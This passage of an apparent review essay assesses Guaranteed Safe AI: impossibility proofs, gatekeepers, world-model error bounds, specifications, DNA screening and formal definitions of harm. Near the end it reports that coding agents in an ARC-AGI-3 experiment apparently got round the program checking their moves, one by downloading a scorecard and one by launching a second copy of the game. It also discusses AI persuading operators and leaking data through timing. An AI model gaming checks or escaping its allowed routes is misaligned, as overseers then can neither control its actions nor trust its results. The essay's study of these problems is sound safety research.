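- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an *AGI* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

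The simplest version of their proof concerns a system A that always gives an answer, and always the same one to the same question. Its task is to say whether programs stop. Consider a program that works like this:

1. Ask A whether this very program stops.
2. If A answers "yes", run for ever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

If A answers "yes", the program runs forever and the answer is false. If A is safe, it therefore never answers "yes", so the program stops. Anyone who trusts A can prove this in a few lines, but A can't answer "yes" without making the answer false. Training A to handle this program doesn't help, because there is another program that the improved system A′ can't handle.

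Limiting the problem to a finite time doesn't help either. For any number of steps T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program with a short proof that it won't stop within T steps. If T is a trillion, the system A has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost a trillion steps. They also relax the definition of safety to let A give probabilities that are wrong by up to 0.25. Even then, if A always stops, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99% but for which A gives no answer.

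The proofs are valid, but their definition of AGI is so strict that failing a single problem of this kind disqualifies a system. People would fail a similar test. If someone asks Alice, who never lies, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", both "yes" and "no" would be false, so she has to stay silent. Everyone else can then truthfully say that the correct answer is "no", but nobody would conclude that Alice is less intelligent than they are.

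Panigrahy and Sharan also use "safe" to mean only "truthful", so an AI that correctly explains how to make a poison counts as safe. In GS AI, a verifier that does not approve the troublesome program is working as intended. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that looser definitions might allow a system to have all three properties. They suggest, more speculatively, that general-purpose systems may encounter problems in practice that refer to the system itself.

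### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws the strongest conclusion, arguing in the June preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that an AI can't be both fully general and verifiably safe in any lasting way.

Gumbau Mezquita first argues that finite hardware does not avoid Rice's theorem. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a formula of first-order logic is true in every finite structure. A certificate covering every possible finite hardware configuration therefore cannot be obtained in general. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that an exhaustive search can check one fixed configuration, although in the worst case it would take far too long. He concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast for all such problems.

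His second argument concerns self-modification. Let Φ be the rule by which a system rewrites itself, so that program x becomes program Φ(x). He assumes that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that the result depends only on what the old program computes. With one further technical condition, no algorithm can decide for every x whether the rewrite changes x's safety status. The proof again uses Rice's theorem, which applies because whether a program's safety status changes in the next rewrite depends only on what the program computes.

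From this, Gumbau Mezquita infers that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate. That doesn't follow, because the theorem rules out a single algorithm that works for all programs, but a particular program can still have a proof. Suppose a pump controller rewrites its planning code every night, but every version gives the planner one second, outputs 0 if no answer arrives, and lowers any pressure above 10 bar to 10. Even if the controller's behaviour never stops changing, a verifier can prove that it always outputs a pressure of at most 10 bar, provided that the rewriting can't alter these instructions.

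He also proves that a system can pass every check and still misbehave elsewhere if the verifier examines only finitely many of its responses. This is a good argument against relying on tests, and Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar one. But he mistakenly applies it to every verifier that finishes in finite time. Dafny's proof about the absolute-value program covers infinitely many inputs because the verifier analyzes the code instead of sampling its outputs.

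Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting how a system may rewrite itself can make his theorem inapplicable, while also reducing the system's capacity for self-improvement. He says much the same about proof-carrying code, which would stop an AI from taking safe actions whose proofs are too long. This is close to Omohundro's position that engineers should build only what they can verify. The two disagree about whether the resulting system would still be general enough to be worth having. None of these theorems measures how much ability a system loses by being made verifiable.

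### Narrow guarantees and grave risks

Dickson argues that if nobody can guarantee that a drone will never hurt people or a chatbot will never misinform them, a guarantee against losing control of a powerful AI is even less likely. Ammann agrees that GS AI is a poor fit for chatbots, and adds that it is also less suitable where chaotic dynamics dominate or the outcome depends on what particular individuals do. Electricity demand from a million households is fairly predictable because their choices average out, but one employee's response to a persuasive message is harder to predict.

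Yet the systems she wants to contain include some that could model and exploit human psychology. A commenter asked her how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of it. Another suggested assuming that a person is safe from any message shorter than N bits, then limiting each use of the AI to one bit and allowing the person only N uses. The proposal is coherent, but nobody knows a safe value for N, and the AI could leak more information through its response times. An AI restricted to a few hundred yes-or-no answers would also be useless for most work.

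Hatfield-Dodds replied to Ammann that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that GS AI is feasible, and about general AI when they argue that it is necessary. The complaint is fair, even though, as he noted, these are often different people. Ammann's best answer is that narrow guarantees can reduce grave risks indirectly, such as by securing power grids and water systems, and that the same workflow could produce many such guarantees. One commenter objected that better software security isn't really an AI safety agenda. Another replied that without it, a hostile state could steal a careful developer's most powerful model. Both have a point, because secure software protects against theft and sabotage but not against manipulation.

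The dispute over DNA synthesis also shows that a narrower guarantee is easier to prove but leaves more to human judgment. Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to be asking for a machine that proves each DNA sequence safe for humans, which he thinks would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In his comments on Ammann's reply, Omohundro says they meant a much simpler machine, which would provably refuse to make any sequence that wasn't on a biosafety board's approved list. Engineers might well achieve this, but the proof would involve no biology, so the board would have to judge every new sequence and researchers would have to wait for its decision.

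Hatfield-Dodds also called GS AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender replied that the main paper was less than a year old and that ARIA was funding projects that should serve as tests. ARIA has since moved much of its money to verified software, so Hatfield-Dodds's challenge about AI that acts in the physical world remains largely unanswered.

### Is this the machine in the proof?

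Even a perfect proof might not describe the machine that is actually in use. Dickson asks how the owner of a DNA synthesiser could know that its circuits match the ones in the proof, without manufacturing defects or secret backdoors. Someone who uses an AI over the internet can't even see the machine it runs on, let alone check it.

Ammann replies that cryptography can tie a certificate to a system. For example, the certificate can include a *hash*, a short number computed from the software that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character. A secure chip computes the hash of the software it is about to run and signs the result with a secret key. An outsider can then check the signature and compare the signed hash with the one in the certificate.

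This works well for software, but the chip could be a fake, and Ammann accepts that people also need to know that nobody has tampered with the hardware. A hash also cannot show that a tank's walls are as thick as the world model assumes. Rival governments that check each other's certificates would therefore still need inspectors or trusted manufacturers to know that the certificates describe the machines in use.

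### From tool to agent

Some advocates would avoid dangerous agents by building only tools, which solve the problems people give them and have no goals of their own. Tegmark (2025), in a later talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, proposes using powerful networks to write verified code instead of deploying the networks directly. Hatfield-Dodds considers tool AI unstable because somebody will turn the tool into an agent with a few lines of code. The code would repeatedly ask the tool which action would be best and have it write each answer as commands for a robot.

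Omohundro agrees that the conversion is easy, and says in the discussion of Ammann's reply that this is why he wants gatekeepers between AI systems and the equipment they could misuse. The loop doesn't bypass a gatekeeper, because every command still needs a proof. But the specification has to cover whole sequences of commands. Opening either of two valves alone may be harmless even if opening both would cause an explosion, so a gatekeeper that checks each command separately could approve both.

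A robot with no gatekeeper is the harder problem. Omohundro notes that governments could control dangerous AI more easily if it required trillion-dollar data centres, but he fears that models small enough to run on a phone may soon be able to cause harm. His answer therefore requires gatekeepers on any equipment such a model could use to do serious damage.

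## Can a formal model of the world be good enough?

A gatekeeper can block a harmful command only if its world model predicts the harm. If the model leaves out a cause of harm, the verifier may approve the command with a valid proof. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that GS AI hasn't solved the safety problem, only "moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather have researchers work out directly which threats they fear and why. Dickson gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that bugs wouldn't make the onboard software fail, but no guarantee that the craft would land or that a short circuit wouldn't stop the computer.

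Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that every GS AI guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model must be true but need not be exact.

### True but not exact

Suppose the seal on a chemical tank is reliable below 50°C. A model that predicts 43.2°C for noon tomorrow will almost certainly be at least slightly wrong, but one that predicts "below 50°C" will be right whether the temperature turns out to be 43°C or 28°C. The second model is a sound overapproximation of the tank, and it gives the verifier all the information it needs about the temperature.

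A model is *nondeterministic* when it gives a set of possible values without probabilities. This is a weaker claim than assigning a probability to each value. A model that makes every temperature between 20°C and 50°C equally likely implies that the tank stays below 35°C half the time. That is false if there is a furnace next door, though it may still be true that the temperature stays between 20°C and 50°C.

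*Imprecise probability* gives a range for a probability instead of a single figure, as in the pump example. Say the engineers know only that the tank exceeds 50°C on at most 1% of days. Below 50°C, the seal has at most a 0.1% chance of failing on any day. Nobody has tested it above 50°C, so the model allows any chance of failure up to 100%. The verifier assumes the worst:

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.01099

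The seal therefore has at most a 1.1% chance of failing on a given day, even though the engineers don't know how it behaves when hot.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in the same way, because they doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. The model lists what a person might do, and the verifier has to show that the plan is safe in every case. Suppose an operator can switch off the tank's cooling, which would let the temperature reach 70°C. The chance of this, estimated from past records, may be one in a thousand, but that estimate is useless if the AI can persuade the operator to do it. The nondeterministic model remains true, because it includes the possibility that the operator switches off the cooling on any day. The drawback is that the plan must be safe at 70°C.

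The list also has to include everything that matters, because the guarantee may fail if it omits an operator who pours in the wrong chemical. A list that allows the operator to do anything is certainly true, but no plan would pass, since the operator could drill a hole in the tank. In the discussion of Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can avoid being vacuous in this way. The tank example shows that some can, but it is much less clear how many dangerous situations have a model that is both true and narrow enough to be useful.

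Dickson also argues that formal models need detailed data about the world's initial state. Ammann replies that only exact predictions need this. If the tank starts somewhere between 20°C and 25°C, the verifier can begin with the whole range. This works as long as the range grows slowly. In a chaotic system where each step doubles the uncertainty, an uncertainty of 0.01°C grows to more than 10°C after ten steps.

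A model can often leave out microscopic detail too. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to simulate, but replacing it with three extra springs worked well enough for the robot to beat most people. She notes, however, that nobody has certified a limit on the error of this substitute. The robot can do without one because losing the occasional point is acceptable, but a safety guarantee requires one.

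Dalrymple and colleagues argue that good models must be possible wherever AI is really dangerous, since an AI would have to predict the world well to carry out a complicated harmful plan reliably. This doesn't seem to follow, because an attacker needs accurate predictions for only one plan, and can choose a plan that is easy to predict, while the verifier has to limit the risk of every plan it approves.

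### How errors add up

No model will be right every time, so Dalrymple and colleagues calculate what occasional errors do to a guarantee. Suppose the proof covers n steps, and at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε. The model is then right at every step with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

When it is right throughout, the proof applies, so the system meets its specification with at least this probability.

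| Length of operation | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0.905 | 0.999 |
| One step per second for a day (86,400) | 0.0002 | 0.917 |
| One step per second for a year (31,536,000) | almost 0 | almost 0 |

To keep the figure for a year at 0.9, ε would have to be about three in a billion. The formula is pessimistic because it counts every error as a violation, although most may be harmless. It also assumes that the chance of an error stays below ε whatever happened at earlier steps. Without that assumption, the lower bound is 1 − nε, which for 1,000 steps at ε = 0.0001 is 0.900 instead of 0.905.

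It is hard to see how anyone would know ε. One way to estimate it is to count errors, but by the same arithmetic as for testing, a limit of one in a million takes about three million correct predictions in a row. If engineers instead tested the whole system without a model, they would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that at least 99.9% of its 1,000-step runs are safe, which is also three million steps. Estimating ε by counting thus takes as much data as the testing that GS AI is supposed to improve on. But with a model, engineers can reuse the observations when they install a new AI in the same plant, and they can discover a wrong prediction without an accident.

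The observations also have to resemble the situations the AI will create. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot trained mostly in the main corridor of a warehouse. The robot finds a shortcut it has rarely visited. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the model has no data on the forklifts there.

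An AI that compares many plans makes this worse, because it tends to pick plans that look better in the model than they are. If the model is wrong about one plan in a million and the AI compares ten million plans, about ten will look better or worse than they are, and the most attractive plan may well be one of those ten. So ε has to hold for the plans the AI chooses, not just on average over ordinary plans.

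Researchers have methods for limiting the difference between a learned model and its environment, for example by comparing the probabilities of what happens next in each. According to Delgrange, current estimates are conservative and often assume that the data distribution stays the same or that the agent has explored every state. He proposes updating the estimates while the robot works, so that the verifier treats the shortcut as uncertified until there are enough data about it. His proposal is a research agenda and has not yet been demonstrated.

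For engineered machines, physics can provide limits that don't depend on counting errors. A 2-kilowatt heater can't warm 1,000 litres of water by more than about 1.7°C per hour, whatever else is unknown about the tank. Dalrymple and colleagues would have the specification require the system to stay within the conditions where the physical theory is known to be accurate. But Tegmark and Omohundro list finding a general method for bounding the errors of physical approximations as an unsolved problem. The engineers may also have overlooked a second heater. If they think there is a 1% chance of this, and the proof fails in that case, they can't be more than 99% confident in the guarantee, whatever they calculate about the first heater.

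Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, expect real use to violate designers' assumptions, because sensors degrade, surroundings change and people behave unpredictably. They consider complete verification infeasible for robots in the open world, and want robots to check during operation whether the assumptions still hold and to act cautiously when they don't. Hatfield-Dodds also favours runtime monitoring, but says it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That is unfair to GS AI, because a guarantee that holds only while the model is right gives people a good reason to keep checking the model.

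### The dispute over DNA synthesis

A DNA synthesis machine makes DNA to order, and somebody could order the genes of a dangerous virus. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that such machines "would not operate without a proof of safety". Omohundro has since explained that he meant a list of approved sequences, which the machine could check without a model of biology.

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Omohundro, give a more ambitious example, in which a "bioengineering agent" verifies that the risk of harmful uses of a given sequence stays below a conservative limit. Its world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. Hatfield-Dodds objects that biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and that such a proof would require quantum chemistry. Dickson argues that predicting a virus's virulence would require simulating an entire human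 body at the molecular level.

Ammann agrees that it would be hopeless to predict, say, how many times an infected person will cough. She argues that a much simpler check can guarantee that a virus doesn't infect people:

1. List every protein that the virus's genes encode.
2. List every protein on the surface of human cells.
3. For each pair, model a tiny patch of cell membrane, with a radius of 100 nanometres, to find out whether the viral protein can get the virus into the cell.
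4. Approve the sequence if no pair allows entry.

With ten viral proteins and 3,000 human ones, simulating each pair takes 30,000 small simulations, and there is no need to simulate a whole body. Cell entry is a clever overapproximation of harm, because a virus has to enter a cell to multiply, but many viruses that enter cells do little harm.

However, the check isn't sound as Ammann states it. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, which a list of proteins leaves out. HIV normally uses two human proteins together, a receptor and a co-receptor, so checking one protein at a time could miss it. Including every pair of human proteins would raise the number of simulations from 30,000 to about 450 million. A sequence can also be dangerous without belonging to a virus that infects people, for example if it encodes a toxin or a virus that kills crops. Finally, each simulation would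 need a proof that it never underestimates a protein's ability to enable entry into a cell.

Engineers could try to close these gaps, but a broader check would also block more harmless sequences. Ammann acknowledges that even the simple version would rule out some helpful gene therapies, many of which use modified viruses to carry genes into cells. Blocking everything that binds to human membrane proteins would rule out many important drugs. She therefore sketches a second stage, in which researchers develop an antibody against each potentially dangerous protein. The machines would reject a sequence only if no antibody worked, and a monitoring system would look for approved but risky sequences in the environment.

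This would permit many more useful sequences, but it would give up the original guarantee. The machine would make things that can enter human cells, and safety would depend on hospitals getting the right antibody to patients in time. Ammann herself says the plan is beyond current capabilities.

For now, the defensible guarantees are those that need no model of disease. A machine can provably refuse everything that isn't on an approved list, or provably refuse only certain named pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues count the second among the easier goals, but that machine would make a dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to name. The sceptics have the stronger argument so far about more ambitious guarantees, which do need a model of disease, although Dickson is wrong that this model would have to simulate a whole body.

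### Models that AI systems write as code

Ammann expects AI to help people build formal models much faster, and points to WorldCoder, a 2024 system in which a language model writes a Python program that takes a situation and an action and calculates what happens next. The language model revises the program as it interacts with its environment. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this approach from designs in which the language model itself serves as the simulation. Once written, the program runs without further calls to the language model. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), WorldCoder needs less data than usual and can adapt to a new environment by editing its code. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a search procedure that corrects such programs using feedback from running them.

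These early systems worked only in text games and simple grid worlds. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) models two Atari video games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. It replaces the single large program with hundreds of small ones, each describing one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". The system combines the programs' predictions by turning each into probabilities, raising them to the power of a learned weight and multiplying the results.

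Suppose the player presses "left" while standing against a wall. One program, with a weight of 1, gives 80% to moving left, 10% to standing still and 10% to moving right. Another, with a weight of 2, gives 10%, 80% and 10%. The products are 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008 for moving left, 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064 for standing still and 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001 for moving right. After rescaling, the probability of standing still is 88%.

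The system saw a demonstration of under 1,000 frames, less than a minute of play, and then practised for at most 3,000 steps. Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared it with WorldCoder and with PPO, a standard method that trains a neural network by trial and error without a world model. A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's in a game to 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must find a key to get a positive score.

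| Method | Practice | Pong | Pong with three balls and opponents | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | Up to 3,000 steps | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | Up to 3,000 steps | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 |
| PPO | 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 |

PoE-World learned quickly, and it found the key even though the demonstration never earned any points. It also found the key on a rearranged level with extra enemies and ladders, without a new demonstration. But it lost at Pong, while PPO won easily after 20 million steps. It also relies on a separate program to detect objects in the picture. The researchers had to adjust that program by hand for each game, so they couldn't try the full set of Atari games.

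Neural simulators avoid this manual work by learning directly from the images, but they have their own failures. Piriyakulkij and colleagues report that one of them, Diamond, still sometimes predicts that players will teleport or pass through walls after learning from nearly 100 hours of play. Such errors are especially bad for a verifier, which might approve a plan that depends on them.

PoE-World's errors are different but would also undermine a guarantee. According to its developers, no program a system can realistically learn will simulate Atari perfectly, so PoE-World tends to allow too many possible futures. This resembles a sound overapproximation but isn't one, because the system fits its probabilities to the data without bounding them and also learns hard constraints, which may exclude something that really happens.

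The task is easier when the rules are already written down. In 2025, Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method for games, also under the name "code world models". It translates a game's rules from ordinary language into a Python simulator, in which a search algorithm looks for good moves, according to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026). The rules of chess are complete, and much shorter than a description of how to play well. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same comparison to argue that a readable world model may be easier to obtain than a readable AI. But a chemical plant has no complete rulebook. Writing and revising simulators can also require a lot of computation, as *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out.

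The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests what happens without a rulebook. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, instructed an AI coding agent to play them as follows:

1. Write a Python model of the game and revise it until it reproduces every observation so far.
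2. Simplify the code by replacing special cases with general rules.
3. Use the model to plan a series of moves.
4. Have a separate program carry out the moves, which stops as soon as the game's screen differs from the prediction.

With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and averaged 58.12% on the benchmark's score, which compares the agent's number of moves with the number people need. With the older GPT-5.4, it completed 8 games and averaged 41.29%. On one game, though, the older model scored 100% and the newer one 57.80%. Rodionov had no access to the private games, and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators describe the public games as an easier demonstration set.

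We learn more about safety from how the system checks its model than from its score. A program that reproduces every past observation can still predict the next one incorrectly, and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models* notes that there is generally no complete verifier for a model of an unknown environment. Rodionov's system detects errors in its model by making moves in the real game. A mistake there wastes a few moves, but in a chemical plant it could cause the accident that the model was supposed to prevent.

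The agent could also bypass the program that checks its moves. In earlier versions of the experiment, one agent appears to have downloaded a scorecard or similar material from the internet, and another appears to have started a second copy of the game to test moves. Rodionov has since closed these routes. No matter how good its world model was, a real gatekeeper would have to control every route by which the AI could act.

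Some recent designs combine code with neural simulation. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent keeps the state of a virtual world in a program, and a neural video model turns that state into realistic images. A verifier could prove that a door in the program stays locked, but not that the images always show it closed.

### Where usable models exist, and what would change minds

The best models today are of things whose rules people wrote, such as games and websites, where the rulebook or code already determines what can happen. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes a system that represents websites as a limited number of states, with transitions between them that a program can check. The next best models are of machines in known or controllable surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues cite hand-built models for aircraft and self-driving cars, and Ammann considers electrical grids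 and supply chains promising. Epidemic simulators are useful for research, but their forecasts don't put a sound limit on what might happen. Models of persuasion and the effects of new DNA sequences are even further from providing such a limit.

A demonstration in the physical world would be strong evidence against the sceptics. For example, a team could publish an error limit for a model of part of an electrical grid, let an opponent choose the plans, and stay within the limit for millions of steps without refusing most useful work. For DNA, the equivalent would be a screen that catches every known human virus, including those its designers didn't use in building it, and still accepts most ordinary orders. Advocates should become less confident if such limits repeatedly prove false, or are so cautious that the gatekeeper blocks nearly everything.

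Experiments like Rodionov's could provide some evidence now, because his system records each mismatch between prediction and game. Researchers could use these records to estimate how often a program that has matched every observation so far gets the next step wrong. If that rate fell to one in a million on new games, Ammann's hope that AI can help build the models would look much more realistic. At a rate of one in a hundred, the formula would put the probability that a 1,000-step guarantee holds at only about 0.00004.

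## Can safety be written in logic?

Even a perfect world model would only predict outcomes, and somebody would still have to specify which ones are unacceptable. Suppose the owners of a chemical plant want an AI to run it without polluting the air nearby. They first have to decide what they mean by this, perhaps that nobody outside the plant should breathe more than a certain amount of sulphur dioxide in an hour. Then they have to translate that into a formula without changing its meaning. The formula also has to protect the neighbours even when a capable AI is looking for the easiest way to satisfy it. If the formula limits the reading of a monitor at the north fence, the AI may satisfy it by releasing the gas at the south fence.

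Critics of GS AI expect the finished formula to differ from what people meant, a problem that *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the "intent-specification gap". The size of the gap depends heavily on what people are trying to specify.

### A rule about memory

A buffer is a block of memory that a program sets aside for data. If the program writes past the end of it, it overwrites whatever comes next, and attackers can use such overflows to take over a computer. For a buffer with n places, numbered from 0, the rule against this is

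□ ∀i (Write(i) ⇒ 0 ≤ i < n)

The formula means that whenever the program writes to place i, that place lies inside the buffer. Programmers agree that they want this, and the formula expresses it exactly. But if they mistakenly write "≤ n" instead of "< n", the formula allows a write just past the end of the buffer, and a verifier would prove the faulty rule just as easily. The correct version leaves an AI nothing to exploit, because it states the goal itself rather than something that usually accompanies it.

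AI systems can already help to write specifications of this kind. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes 3DGen, which uses AI to translate the prose of internet standards into a specialised formal language. A compiler then turns this description into a program that reads incoming data and provably makes no memory errors. 3DGen has produced such programs for 20 standard formats. The proof doesn't show that the AI translated the standard correctly, so the system also generates tests to check and refine the description.

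The rule concerns only the program's own memory. A commenter on Dickson's essay gave an example of what this leaves out. A program may satisfy a complete specification of its own behaviour and still send a series of ordinary requests that triggers a bug in an old version of MySQL and crashes someone else's database server. The specification can't mention the bug, because nobody knows about it, and a rule against affecting anything outside the program would make the program useless. Its owners could restrict it to requests that the server's owner has approved, which might settle who is to blame for the crash but wouldn't prevent it.

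### Translating a request

Small requests can also be ambiguous. Lahiri's example is "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Either meaning is easy to formalise, but an AI that guesses wrong will prove that its program meets a specification the user didn't intend.

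A specification can also be too weak. GPT-4 wrote one in Dafny for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear in the result twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies both conditions. Requiring an element to appear in the result *exactly when* it appears in both lists corrects this.

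An automated check found this error. It takes an example with a known correct answer, changes the answer, and counts how many of the wrong answers the specification rules out. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct result is 2, 3. Four wrong answers show the difference:

| Wrong answer | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| 2, 2, 3 | Ruled out | Ruled out |
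| 2 | Allowed | Ruled out |
| Empty list | Allowed | Ruled out |

In the full evaluation, the check found three specifications that reviewers had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

The check needs correct answers to start from, and Lahiri stresses that only the user can ultimately supply these. TiCoder, a system he helped develop, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they give different outputs, and asks the user whether a possible output is correct. For example, it might ask whether the common elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should be [2, 2]. Answering "no" rules out every program that keeps duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder.

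This is encouraging, but the study was small, and most of the results Lahiri reports come from his own group and concern short, self-contained programs. On a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, postconditions written by language models caught one bug in eight, which makes them useful for finding bugs but far from a full specification. Several of these experiments used GPT-4 or older models, so current models may well translate more faithfully. But a request like "remove duplicates" would still be ambiguous, and an AI would still have to notice that it should ask what the user means.

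Lahiri also points out that it is unclear what a postcondition should be for software that reacts to events as they arrive. AI agents are even harder to specify. *Agents as Software* (2026) describes their behaviour as "only partially specified" and suggests logics in which some terms keep their ordinary-language meaning. Such specifications are easier to write, but every check then requires an AI to interpret those terms.

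### Conflicting rules on the road

"The car never hits anything" is easy to write in temporal logic, as □¬collision. But when a collision is unavoidable, this formula is false whatever the car does, so by this standard braking is no better than accelerating.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the *rulebooks* that the self-driving car company nuTonomy used to deal with such cases. Each rule gives every possible outcome a number, which is 0 if the car complies fully and higher the worse the violation. A rule for a speed limit of 45 kilometres per hour can count the seconds the car spends above it. A rule about injuries can measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone at least slows down first.

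The rulebook also ranks the rules by priority, though it may leave some pairs unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, wherever it violates a rule more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. Suppose that there is an obstacle ahead and the car has four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane line | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
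| A | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| B | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| C | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| D | No | Yes | No | Longest |

The rule against blocked paths ranks highest and the preference for short ones lowest. B is the best path if staying in the lane ranks above keeping a distance from the obstacle, and C is best if that order is reversed. If nobody has ranked these two rules, the rulebook doesn't determine whether B or C is better, and the developers are free to choose. D is always worse than C because it is longer and no better in any other way.

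Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulations set the priorities after a public debate. One of their examples shows why people might want that debate. The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding those that are someone else's. If the car can only hit an obstacle in its own lane or swerve into oncoming traffic, it hits the obstacle, which seems reasonable. But under a strict ranking, no gain on a lower rule can make up for any loss on a higher one, so the car would also choose a fatal crash that is someone else's fault over a scratched bumper that is its own fault. An engineer could add a higher rule about deaths, but only after thinking of such a case.

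Dalrymple and colleagues propose a rulebook as the specification for a GS AI self-driving car, with a smaller set of core rules for its backup system. A rulebook ranks outcomes without dividing them into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so a guarantee also needs a limit, such as a maximum probability of an at-fault collision per journey. Like Seshia and colleagues' specifications, the rules apply to the whole car, not to its perception network. But they still contain terms like "human body", to which a neural predicate may give the wrong meaning.

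### "Do no harm"

A list of rules for a general-purpose assistant is much harder to write in advance. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts, so the verifier would need a very detailed model of the world. If the chatbot only had to avoid advice that it *believes* is harmful, the verifier would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about whether someone has been harmed.

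The philosopher Ben Bradley called the notion of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved ones. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define it formally instead. They start from a causal model, which consists of variables and equations that determine how some variables depend on others. Each outcome o has a utility u(o) for the person concerned, from 0 to 1. There is also a default utility d, the standard against which the outcome counts as bad. An action x then harms the person if two conditions hold:

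1. The outcome is worse than the default: u(o) < d.
2. There is an alternative action x′ such that doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than some better outcome o′.

The usual test for a cause is to ask what would have happened without it, but this sometimes gives the wrong answer. In an example of Bradley's, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. He would have died without the heart attack anyway, yet it clearly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues therefore let the test hold some facts fixed as they actually were. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill Batman and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

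Their main example is a self-driving car that comes upon a stationary car on a motorway. It swerves into the safety fence, which injures its driver, Bob. If it had done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car and injured him much more severely. Being unhurt has a utility of 1, being injured 0.5 and being severely injured 0, and the default is 1. The first condition holds because Bob's utility, 0.5, is below the default. For the second, we suppose the car had not swerved, but hold fixed the fact that it did not hit the stationary car. It then hits nothing and Bob is unhurt, so the swerve harmed him by this definition.

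That verdict seems too harsh, so Beckers and colleagues define *strict harm*, which also requires that the alternative would not actually have led to something worse. Swerving did not strictly harm Bob, since doing nothing would have led to a utility of 0. But Bob claims that if the car had alerted him, he could have steered around the obstacle unhurt. If he is right and the model includes this option, the swerve did strictly harm him.

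A gatekeeper using this definition would run into the same difficulty. If the car can only swerve or do nothing, a rule against all harm forbids both. A rule against strict harm permits the swerve, but only if the model contains no better option. The result depends just as much on the default. A waiter who receives no tip is harmed if the default includes a tip, as it plausibly does in the United States but not in much of Europe. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage because it shows exactly where people disagree. For a safety specification, someone has to choose a default for every kind of situation the AI may encounter.

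### A counterexample and a rival definition

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a case in which this definition seems to blame the wrong person. A soldier is drowning in a river, and his officer could try to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, and suppose that the officer had attempted the rescue, neither sharpshooter fires and the soldier lives. By the definition, the officer's decision harmed the soldier, who would have died whatever the officer did. Strict harm gives the same verdict, because a rescue attempt would not have made things worse. The verdict is very doubtful, and it depends on holding a fact fixed, the same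 step that gave the right answer for Batman.

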